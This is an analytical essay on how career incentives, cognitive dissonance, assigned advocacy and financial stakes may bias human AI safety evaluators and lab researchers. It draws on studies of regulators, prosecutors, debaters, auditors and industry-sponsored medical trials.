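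SEC lawyers who left for law firms differed little from other SEC lawyers, except that they won larger damages in cases that involved damages. The differences were clearest among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

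To check whether these were simply better lawyers, deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. They also point out that only the lawyers heading for specialist firms were unusually tough, whereas if ability were the whole explanation, the best lawyers should have been tough wherever they went next. Even among those heading for specialist firms, some outcomes were weaker for lawyers who were based in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff, which might be a sign of favours.

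The evidence on bank regulators is less direct. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More officials left for the private sector in places and years when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they traded leniency for jobs. But strict enforcement also makes banks want staff who understand the regulator, regardless of how a particular official behaved. Lucca and colleagues compared states and years rather than individual decisions, and they call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent".

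"The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" supports an explanation called regulatory schooling, in which officials learn complicated rules and banks then hire them for that knowledge. This could be harmful because it gives officials a reason to favour rules that are more complicated than necessary. AI evaluators could similarly come to favour elaborate testing regimes that only people like them know how to run, though there is no evidence yet that they do.

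### Why the results differ

Kempf suggests that the findings disagree because the studies look at different things. Studies that follow officials into industry in general tend to find that the revolving door makes them more diligent, while those that look at an official's dealings with the particular company that later hired them tend to find favours. The same official can be more diligent overall and still favour a future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patents granted by examiners who left received 6–9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, even though those granted to a future employer received fewer.

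What the employer gains also matters. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its application, since that helps justify its fees. A firm that defends companies against the SEC, however, probably gets more clients when the SEC is tough. The firm can also see from court records how good a lawyer is.

A newer study, *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026), fits this explanation less well. It examined 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled criminal cases against companies between 2001 and mid-2025. Of these, 460 left for private practice, where pay is much higher. A prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, compared with about $550,000 for a non-equity partner at a top law firm and $1.9 million for an equity partner.

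Cases against companies ended without a guilty plea or a trial 37% of the time when the prosecutor later went into private practice, compared with 30% otherwise. The study classes these outcomes as lenient, and they include agreements not to press charges. Fines were also about $28,500 smaller when the prosecutor later made that move. The pattern was clearest when a large law firm defended the company, but the comparison isn't limited to prosecutors who later joined that same firm.

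Miller and Curry tried to account for sorting by using traits such as law school ranking and year of qualification to predict who would leave. Their result held, but people differ in ways those traits don't capture. Offices also don't assign cases at random, and Miller and Curry don't claim that the hope of a job caused the leniency.

Lawyers who later joined private firms looked tough at the SEC but lenient in criminal cases. One possible reason is that deHaan and colleagues could study only cases the SEC had filed, not investigations that ended without charges, where leniency would be easiest to hide. They did check cases with heavy media coverage, which lawyers would have found harder to drop, and found no sign of leniency.

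Another possible reason is that prosecutors can be tough on executives and gentle with companies. Miller and Curry suggest that convicting an individual can build a prosecutor's reputation, while negotiating a settlement with a company shows future employers that the prosecutor is reasonable. Similarly, an AI evaluator might impress a lab by finding a spectacular flaw in its model, but still avoid saying that the lab shouldn't have released the model.

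All these studies measured people's actions, not their beliefs. An examiner who approves a weak patent may know it is weak, or may think it is stronger than it is because she wants to join the firm. Miller and Curry also mention the possibility that people adopt the outlook of a group they want to join, which sociologists call anticipatory socialization. If that happened to an AI evaluator, her views would start to change before she had a job offer.

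### What cooling-off rules do

Many governments limit what officials may do after they leave. These cooling-off rules can ban a new job for a time, but the main American rule is milder. It lets senior federal employees immediately join a company they used to regulate, but for one year they may not contact their old agency about its business, or represent or advise foreign entities.

The rule applies only above a certain salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used this threshold and the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 to study how much officials value their prospects in industry. In 33 agencies, suspiciously many people earned just under the threshold. These people had won more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but their progress slowed as they neared it. They were also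 more likely to leave the government and, if they left, to become lobbyists.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies respond to the rule, giving up $6,400 each on average. The 49% presumably refers only to people near the threshold, because the study's figures imply an average salary of about $86,000, and someone earning that much has no need to avoid the threshold.

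A rule change at the SEC provides a useful test. The agency had exempted many of its middle managers, arguing that the restriction made recruitment difficult. According to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*, the agency's inspector general criticised the exemption in 2011, and in 2013 the SEC announced that it no longer had undue trouble finding qualified people. Staff began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014, after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just worsened, increased their enforcement.

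This suggests that the hope of a job had been making them more lenient, whereas deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the same agency who were bound for specialist firms were tougher. The two studies cover different periods and use different measures. Both results could be right if lawyers with good prospects bring fewer cases but pursue those cases more aggressively.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model of officials' choices to predict what other policies would do:

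| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of people to government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abolish the one-year rule | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Make lenient officials twice as likely to be caught | −50% | −4.1% |

For each person the government loses, better oversight reduces leniency about three times as much as a longer rule does, according to these estimates. This is partly because staff can escape the rule by staying below the threshold. A 2025 study by Elisa Wirsching, as summarised by PoliSciData, found similar adjustments in Congress. However, the figures are predictions about a mild rule, and a two-year ban on working in the industry at all would probably put off many more recruits.

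Banning all moves into industry could also remove the incentive to do good work. Kempf therefore argues that a ban covering only companies an analyst has recently rated would do less damage. Outlawing explicit deals is unlikely to help much. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that officials and companies can learn from past behaviour what each side expects, without making an agreement that an investigator could find.

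### How far this applies to AI evaluators

AI evaluators have far fewer potential employers than credit analysts. Most of Kempf's analysts who joined a bank went to one they hadn't recently dealt with, so they had little reason to favour any particular bank. An evaluator who tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is in a position closer to that of the patent examiners, because she has already judged three of the companies most likely to hire her.

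A safety researcher who hopes to join one lab could also be harder on its competitors. Kempf cites a study by Ben Lourie of stock analysts who went to work for a company they covered. Before they moved, they became more optimistic about that company and more pessimistic about others.

Many evaluators could also earn much more in industry. Whether this encourages them to do companies favours or to do better work probably depends on the kind of judgement they have to make.

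Some of an evaluator's work is easy to check. If she finds a way to make a model give dangerous instructions, the lab can repeat it and see that she is good at her job, so hoping to work there gives her a reason to look hard for such flaws. Her judgment that a model's overall risk is acceptable is much harder to check. If a credit rating is too generous, investors eventually lose money, but a dangerous model can go years without causing a catastrophe and so look the same as a safe one. If hoping for a lab job makes evaluators lenient, it will probably affect these broad conclusions more than their lists of flaws. This is a guess based on other professions, but researchers could test it.

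The biggest difference is that most outside evaluators have no formal power over a lab. A patent examiner can refuse a patent and a prosecutor can bring charges, but a nonprofit evaluator usually can't stop a release. A lab therefore gains less from an evaluator's leniency and has less reason to reward it. A reassuring report from a respected evaluator can still help a lab with customers and politicians. If governments start to require outside approval before a release, evaluators' leniency will become much more valuable to labs.

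Evaluators also tend to work in teams and publish their methods, so any one person has less room to do favours than an examiner has. Some also want to impress people other than labs. A nonprofit's funders may value alarming findings, which would push its staff to judge labs more harshly.

The hope of an industry job probably influences younger academics' judgment more, since they move to industry far more often. A PhD student with a fair chance of a lab job has much more to gain by pleasing a lab than a tenured professor who doesn't expect to leave. A student who wanted to avoid trouble could also write about something other than the labs' conduct, which a study that only compared published criticisms would miss.

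People who move from a lab to an evaluator could favour their old employer. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who hadn't, though they had data on only 195 lawyer-case pairings. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that regulators favour former employers, but the favouritism fades with time. That would be a reason for an evaluator to wait before assigning a new recruit to evaluate her old lab's models.

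Repeating the patent study with AI evaluators would be very difficult because there are so few. Suppose ten evaluators leave for labs after writing five reports each. A difference as large as the one Miller and Curry found, 37% against 30%, would be three or four extra lenient reports out of 50, which could easily be chance. An experiment would work better. Researchers could ask evaluators which labs they would like to work for, then give them the same test results with different labs' names attached.

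### Rules that could bind evaluators

The American one-year rule covers senior federal employees, so it should apply to senior staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. But the rule's salary threshold is not far below the ceiling on most federal salaries, so many testers probably earn too little to be covered. Even a covered tester could join a lab immediately and advise it on how to pass the government's tests, as long as she didn't contact her old colleagues about them.

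Advice of that kind may also be a problem. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* found that the more former rating analysts an issuer of these securities employed, the more likely its new securities were to get inflated ratings. The analysts may have known how to get high ratings under the agencies' methods, or had friends still working at the agencies. Either way, the harm came after they changed jobs, so a rule about their earlier judgements wouldn't have prevented it.

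The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, has counted more than 100 former senior staff from the Biden administration who joined companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Few of them are likely to have tested models, and the count doesn't show that any of them favoured a future employer while in office.

The federal rule doesn't cover nonprofit evaluators or academics who have never worked for the government. An evaluator could write a cooling-off period into its own contracts, but the narrow ban Kempf suggests would work badly here, because someone who has tested models from every leading lab would be barred from all of them, as under a general ban. Candidates who wanted to keep their options open might then go straight to a lab.

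Credit rating agencies follow a milder rule that AI evaluators could copy. Since 2010, American law has required the agencies to disclose when an analyst moves to a company she helped to rate, and to review her earlier ratings. An AI evaluator would ask a colleague to recheck the last few reports by anyone who leaves for a lab. This wouldn't stop anyone from taking a job. If the evaluator had kept its raw test results, the colleague could draw broad conclusions from them without knowing what the departing researcher had concluded.

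## Whether people come to believe what they are paid to do

A patent examiner who favours a future employer may know that she is doing so. But people might also come to believe in what they do because they are doing it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Someone who feels it can stop what they are doing, as Bengio eventually did, or change their beliefs until the conflict goes away. A safety researcher who doubts that her lab should train its next model, but helps to train it anyway, has the same two options.

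### A lie for one dollar or twenty

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the classic experiment, which was run on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

Next, the experimenter pretended that the study was about expectations, and said that an assistant told some participants beforehand how enjoyable the tasks were. He said the assistant couldn't come that day, and offered some students $1 and others $20 (very roughly $11 and $225 in 2026 money) to fill in and to be on call in future. The next participant was really a young woman working for the experimenters. When she said a friend had found the experiment boring, most students assured her that it was very interesting.

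Afterwards an interviewer, who didn't know how much each student had been paid, asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). A control group did the tasks and the interview but never told the lie. The final analysis included 20 students from each group.

| Group | Average rating of the tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |

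The smaller payment changed opinions more. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that the students who got $20 had a good reason for lying, so they could go on thinking the tasks were dull. The students who got $1 had hardly any excuse and felt better if they decided that what they had said was more or less true.

Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations to check whether the $1 students had worked harder at the lie and talked themselves into it. Raters who didn't know the payments judged the $20 students to be, if anything, slightly more persuasive.

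The theory makes the amount of dissonance depend on a ratio:

> D / (D + C)

D is the weight of everything that conflicts with the act, and C is the weight of everything that justifies it. Suppose the dullness of the tasks has a weight of 6. If $1 provides a justification of 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If $20 provides a justification of 18, it is 6/24, or 0.25. (The weights are invented, since nobody knows how to measure them.)

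### What this would mean for lab salaries

Suppose two researchers both think their lab is reckless. One earns $2 million a year and can tell herself that she works there for the money. The other could earn her current salary at a nonprofit and joined the lab because she believed in its mission. She can't give herself the same reason, so she should feel more pressure to decide that the lab is behaving well. On this theory, a very high salary should change fewer researchers' beliefs than a modest one. People who worry about lab pay usually assume the opposite, that bias grows with the money at stake.

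The second researcher could go on thinking that AI is extremely dangerous but come to exaggerate how much good her lab does. Festinger and Carlsmith also asked how scientifically important the experiment was, because a student could similarly justify the lie by deciding that it had served science. The $1 students gave somewhat higher ratings than the $20 students, though the difference could have been chance.

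Dissonance should be greatest when the reward is only just enough to get someone to act. Earlier, v stood for the extra salary that would make up for everything else an academic loses by moving to industry. The researchers whose beliefs change most should be those whose raise barely exceeds v, provided that v is high because they have doubts about the lab. Someone who hesitates only because she would miss tenure isn't acting against her beliefs by joining.

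Higher pay could reduce how much researchers change their beliefs on average and still increase the total change. Suppose researchers with doubts lower their risk estimates by 6 percentage points if the salary was barely enough for them to join, and by 2 if it was much more than enough. If a lab hires ten researchers for whom the salary was barely enough, their estimates fall by 60 points in total. If the lab had paid more, those ten would have lowered their estimates by only 2 points each, but ten others would have found the higher salary barely enough, joined, and lowered theirs by 6 each. The average change would have been 4 points instead of 6, and the total 80 instead of 60.

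A 1953 experiment had a similar problem. Larger rewards persuaded more people to argue against their own opinions, so those who did it for a large reward were no longer comparable to those who did it for a small one. Festinger and Carlsmith mostly avoided this, since only three students refused the money. But they discarded the results of 11 students, seven of them from the $1 group, including two who told the woman the truth. If those two had disliked the tasks more than most, leaving them out made the $1 group seem to like the tasks more than it did.

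### Nearly 5,000 students and an essay on tuition fees

Psychologists later varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid, partly because the payment results had other possible explanations. People can excuse an act by saying they had no choice, just as they can by saying they were paid $20, so those who argue against their own opinion should change their minds more if they feel they chose to do it.

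Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. "Induced compliance" means getting people to act against their own opinions. The study was modelled on a 1983 experiment that had only ten students in each group and reported a very large effect.

In nearly every laboratory, two groups of students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, supposedly for a committee that was considering an increase. One group was simply told to write the arguments. The other was told that it was completely up to them, and signed a form saying that they understood. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies that the university should look into. All the students then rated their agreement with raising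 fees from 1 to 9.

| Group | Average support for higher fees |
| --- | --- |
| Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for higher fees, instructed to | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 2.14 |

Being told they could refuse made students feel much freer but made no detectable difference to their attitudes. Writing the arguments did shift attitudes, though only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Most of the students had also given their opinion at least a week before. Among them, support for higher fees had risen by about 1 point in those who argued for them and by about half a point in those who wrote about something else, so the essay itself seems to account for only about half a point.

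Dissonance may explain that half point, because students who argued for higher fees reported feeling more conflicted. They may also have found some of their own arguments convincing. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to higher fees, though one might expect discomfort to make people change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because psychologists disagree about how discomfort and opinions should be related once someone has had a chance to change their mind.

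### The replies, and what is left of the theory

In one of several objections from dissonance researchers, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who simply received the instruction still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students might have felt almost as responsible as those who could refuse, and changed their minds for the same reason. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails* that students in nine earlier studies had felt even freer under instruction, yet researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory.

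In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the replication's data based on how free each student said they felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Students who argued for higher fees moved towards that position only if they reported feeling very free. The theory predicts this, but it's a correlation. As Sleegers and colleagues note, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade.

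Other objections concerned the procedure. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* criticizes the replication for not mentioning pilot testing, though Vaidis and colleagues did test the essay topics beforehand. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested that the short warm-up task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people have almost always just been doing something else, such as washing dishes, so an effect this fragile would hardly ever appear in real life. If they are right, it would rarely appear in a lab job either, since such a job is full of distractions.

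Sleegers and colleagues also reviewed 104 earlier essay experiments. The groups averaged about 17 people, but detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take 86 per group. None of the researchers had registered their analysis in advance, and without registration it is easier to find a pattern by trying several analyses. So the replication deserves more weight than the old essay studies combined. The replication team doesn't claim to have disproved the whole theory, which also rests on other kinds of experiment. In 2025, Harmon-Jones and others published a paper arguing that valid replications require valid methods. Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?* responded by asking whether the same standard applied to the original studies.

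The replication supports the finding that people move a little towards a position after arguing for it, but it casts serious doubt, at least for essays, on the claim that they do so mainly when they feel free to refuse. It didn't vary pay, so it didn't test the prediction that lower pay changes people's beliefs more. But low pay and free choice are supposed to work in the same way, by leaving people without an excuse, so the doubt about free choice is also a reason to trust the prediction about pay less. Small experiments from decades ago are too weak a basis for telling a researcher that a bigger salary will protect her judgement.

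### Debaters who argue the side they are given

Most people who argue for a living argue for things they already believe. If a lab's policy staff think its models are safe, they may have taken the job because they thought so. Debating competitions, however, assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) uses this random assignment to study 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online.

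Randomly assigning debaters to sides removes sorting, as a lottery for lab jobs would, so any gap in beliefs that opens up afterwards must come from the assignment. Before the debaters knew the topic or their side, the two groups' beliefs about the relevant facts were the same on average.

In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then filled in a survey just before the debate. For the motion that the European Union should regret introducing freedom of movement, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, did their country more harm than good. A figure above 35% would help the side arguing for the motion. Debaters could win money for accurate answers, which gave them a reason to report what they really thought.

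After those 15 minutes, debaters on the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they thought the convenient facts were to be true, and by 6 points in how likely they thought their side was to win in the other rooms. Schwardmann and colleagues excluded each debater's own room from the second question, so the answers shouldn't reflect confidence in their own speaking. The side they argued had no clear effect on their donations to charities connected with the motion before the debate, and a small effect after it.

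The 7-point gap is between debaters who argued opposite sides. The adjudicators at the online competitions, who knew the motions but argued neither side, gave answers about halfway between the two groups. Arguing a side therefore seems to have moved a typical debater by 3 or 4 points.

An hour of debate didn't clearly narrow the gap. Afterwards it was 5 points on the facts and 8 on the chances of winning, and neither change was statistically significant. Online debaters could name more arguments for the other side than before, so the debaters had been listening. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the online debaters about the facts again at the end of the preliminary rounds, in most cases a day later and after at least one unrelated debate, and about 80% of the gap remained.

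Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. Among more experienced debaters, the gap on the facts was less than half as large, but the gap in confidence was just as large. A community can evidently know about a bias without getting rid of it, since adjudicators expected this one and even overestimated it for the facts, predicting 10 points at the online competitions when it was 8.

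These effects were about a fifth as large as those in comparable laboratory experiments, which suggests that laboratory results overstate the effects in other settings. They also varied widely by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

### From an hour to several years

The effect of arguing for a position must level off, since shifts of 3.5 points every working day would move a researcher by more than 800 points in a year at a lab. Neither the essay study nor the debating study ran long enough to show where it levels off.

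A job may have a larger effect on beliefs than a debate, because an employee defends the same company for years, among colleagues who do the same. A debater may argue for a motion in the morning and against a different one in the afternoon, and the competition ends after a weekend. One result from the competitions suggests that this difference matters. Debaters on the left and right disagreed about some of the facts before each debate, and that disagreement shrank afterwards, but the gap between the assigned sides didn't. Employees have a reason to argue their company's side every day, and Schwardmann and colleagues think disagreement may last only if people keep having such a reason.

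But the debaters were guessing at obscure poll results after 15 minutes without access to research, and few of them can have had firm views about the number. A safety researcher has usually thought about AI risk for years and heard the standard arguments on both sides. She can also test some of her beliefs. If she has argued that a monitoring system catches dangerous behaviour and it then misses an obvious case, she'll find it hard to keep believing it works. She can't test her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this way, so arguing could influence it for longer.

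The debating experiments also provide little evidence about salaries, because the debaters wanted to win but nobody paid them more for arguing one side. If the results carry over to labs, they show how the work changes people's beliefs, and a volunteer with the same duties might be affected just as much. The essay replication suggests that it wouldn't matter much whether a researcher volunteered for the task or her manager assigned it.

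### Which lab jobs involve arguing a case

In AI safety, the work closest to being paid to argue for a position is writing a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. The employer often already hopes to release the model when the writer starts. Staff who answer regulators' questions or lobby on a bill are in a similar position.

Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the debaters' bias to how they prepared. People think up more arguments for their own side and then don't fully correct for this. Suppose a safety-case writer spends a month looking for evidence that a model is safe and finds nine reassuring results and three worrying ones. If she had searched equally hard for both kinds, she might have found six of each. She knows she was looking for reassurance, but the nine-to-three split still seems to her like strong evidence that the model is safe.

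Labs might also prefer writers who already believe the conclusion. Debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched the side they were assigned, so sincere people may write more convincing safety cases. A lab that gave the task to whoever did it best would then be selecting staff for it by their opinions.

Much safety work isn't like this. A researcher studying how a model reaches its answers usually doesn't know what she'll find, and her result may not be what anyone wanted. Red-teamers, whose job is to make models misbehave, collect evidence that a model is dangerous, so by the same reasoning their work should make them more worried. A red-teamer and a safety-case writer could have the same salary and equity at the same lab and still grow further apart in their beliefs, and a study that looked only at pay would miss this.

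The same goes for people outside the labs. A campaigner for a pause in AI development argues one side every day, as do some nonprofit researchers. If a safety-case writer's estimate of the risk fell by 3.5 points and a campaigner's rose by 3.5, their estimates would be 7 points further apart, and half of that change would have nothing to do with the lab.

A lab could measure this by asking 40 of its researchers for a private estimate of the risk from a new model, then drawing lots to decide which 20 prepare the case for release and which 20 the case against. If both groups began at an average of 10%, and the group arguing for release ended at 8% and the other at 12%, the assignment would probably have caused the 4-point gap, though with so few people some of the gap could be luck. Repeating the survey six months later would show whether the gap lasts longer than the day or so that Schwardmann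 and colleagues could measure.

Making the two groups debate each other probably wouldn't make their views converge, since the debaters' views didn't. Schwardmann told Carnegie Mellon University that people may need a more collaborative way of looking for the truth. Until someone finds one that works, a lab would do better to leave the release decision to people who have argued for neither side. At the online competitions, the adjudicators' answers about the facts were slightly more accurate than the debaters'.

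## Whether a financial stake bends judgement of risk

Unlike the debaters, a lab researcher with equity has a financial stake in the answer. Her shares will probably rise if her lab's next model is safe enough to release, and may fall if it isn't. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge what is true or fair in a way that suits one's own interests. It is a form of motivated reasoning, but its prediction about money is the opposite of cognitive dissonance theory's.

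Festinger and Carlsmith's students kept their $20 whatever they thought of the tasks, so the money served only as an excuse. Equity pays more for some answers than for others, so it gives its owner something to hope for. If hopes affect beliefs, a larger stake should bend them further:

> shift in belief = k × (what she has if the answer is yes − what she has if it is no)

Here k measures how strongly wanting something makes her believe it. Suppose her shares will be worth $600,000 if the lab releases the model and $400,000 if it doesn't. Her stake is $200,000. A colleague with five times as many shares has a stake of $1 million and, if k is the same, should be five times as biased. Someone on a fixed salary who would keep her job either way has no stake. Real people's bias probably doesn't grow in exact proportion to their stake, and nobody knows what k is for a safety researcher.

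### One file, two verdicts

The best-known experiments on self-serving bias use a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the motorcyclist, another played the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each then privately guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned an extra $1 if the guess was within $5,000 of the true figure, $30,560 (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with legal fees added every five minutes. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

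In an early version, the motorcyclists' guesses were $14,527 higher on average than the drivers'. The two sides' figures for a fair settlement were $17,709 apart. The larger gap might mean that a stake affects views about what is acceptable more than views about facts, although participants earned nothing for being accurate about fairness.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) then varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The two sides' guesses differed only among people who knew their side from the start. The others had no side yet when they guessed, so only chance could have produced a difference between them. The settlement rates are more informative. Of the pairs who learned their sides late, 94% settled, compared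 with 72% of those who knew from the start. People who had read the file before learning their side apparently couldn't, or didn't, reinterpret it in their own favour afterwards.

This fits the conclusion of *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from how people evaluate information as they take it in. A researcher who joins a lab and then studies its safety evidence is like a participant who learned her side before seeing the evidence. A researcher who studied the evidence before joining is more like a participant who learned her side afterwards, though she will read new evidence as an employee.

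The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Knowing their side early again made participants less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner count this as a successful replication, even though one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

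Most of the participants were students playing for a few dollars, but there is some evidence that professionals do no better. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among practising lawyers too.

### Taking a side without being paid for it

The lawsuit gave each participant both a side and a financial stake, so either could have caused the bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that help separate their effects.

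In one study, 139 auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms read five cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The auditors had good reason to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". Imagining a different client was enough to change their judgements, even though no money depended on their answers.

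The second experiment did vary the financial incentives. Groups of four played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and negotiated the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They earned $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the figure from a panel of eight professors. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, while buyers' agents, who had the same information, estimated $9.8 million.

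Some of these agents received a flat $9, some received a payment that depended on the sale price, and some hoped for a bonus of up to $10 at their client's discretion. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' private estimates, although the agents on a flat fee should have been the most objective if a larger stake means a larger bias. How the agents were paid affected only what they told their clients. Those hoping for a bonus endorsed the client's own valuation without changes 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other groups.

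This is weak evidence against the formula above. There were only 56 agents, spread over two roles and three pay schemes, so each combination had about nine people. The stakes were also tiny, since an agent paid by results gained only 50 cents for every $1 million on the price. An experiment of this size would have detected only a very large effect of pay.

In a third experiment, every agent received a flat $9. Some never met their clients, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. Getting acquainted made no clear difference. The agents were still biased, with the sellers' agents estimating $16.5 million and the buyers' agents $11.3 million.

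Moore and colleagues suggest that money didn't add to the bias because it gives people an obvious excuse for having taken a side, as $20 did for Festinger and Carlsmith's students. The large replication described earlier weakens that explanation. A simpler one is that people who spend an hour working for someone see the matter from that person's point of view, and a difference of a few dollars doesn't change that.

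The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought it had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. Drake Thomas of Anthropic reported that his equity barely affected his decisions, and people seem to be bad at this kind of judgement. But these experiments also support his guess that equity matters less than the people one works with.

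### Who pays for the study

Medicine has the most evidence on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The review combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who sponsored them.

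Studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results only 0.83 times as often (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had looked at this.

The usual checks on trial quality, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, could not explain the difference. A sponsor can influence a study before those checks apply. According to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), companies can affect how researchers frame the question and design the study. An honest, well-run trial might still compare the new drug with a weak dose of its rival. Similarly, an AI lab's safety report could contain only sound tests but leave out the one its model would have failed.

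Sorting could explain some of the gap. Companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, and that alone would produce more favourable results. The ratio also measures only how often results were favourable, not how far they were inflated. According to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, 19 papers measured the size of the drugs' effects but reported it in ways too different to combine.

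The review also doesn't show what the scientists believed. A researcher on a sponsored trial might privately doubt the drug, or might never have seen results that her employer chose not to publish. The review is good evidence that companies' research tends to favour their products, but weak evidence about the effect of owning shares, since the people comparing the studies can have known about few of the scientists' holdings. Researchers could make the same comparison in AI by having outside evaluators test models that labs have already assessed, and counting how often the lab's conclusion was more reassuring.

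### Giving people shares at random

People who own shares differ in other ways from people who don't, so the best way to find out how shares affect opinions is to hand them out by lottery. Two experiments have done this. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) reports one held in Israel before the election of March 2015, and *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo) reports one held in England.

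| | Israel | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,345 Jewish voters | About 2,700 adults |
| What they got | Assets worth about $50 or $100 | £50 to invest |
| How long they traded | Up to seven weeks | Six weeks |
| Change in views | Left-wing vote up 4–6 points, right-wing vote down 4–5 points | Economic values moved right by 9–12% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters |
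| A year later | Voting intentions still shifted | Most of the change remained |

Shareholders don't seem to have voted left for financial gain, although they had a financial reason to. The main difference between left and right in Israel is over peace talks with the Palestinians, and progress in those talks tends to raise share prices. Jha and Shayo arranged for about a third of the shareholders to lose all their assets just before the election, which left them with nothing to gain from the result. Their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held shares. Doubling the stake hardly mattered either. On a scale from 0 (a vote for the right) to 1 (a vote for the left), assets worth $50 moved people by 0.044 and assets worth $100 by about 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance.

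Shareholders came to expect a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, but not to do more for them personally. Jha and Shayo think trading taught people about economic risks they had previously ignored. Participants don't seem to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the political questions came in separate, anonymous surveys and only one person mentioned elections when asked what the study was for.

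In the terms used here, this is conversion, but it may not be capture, because a voter who learned that her opinion had changed because she started reading the financial news might well be content with the new opinion.

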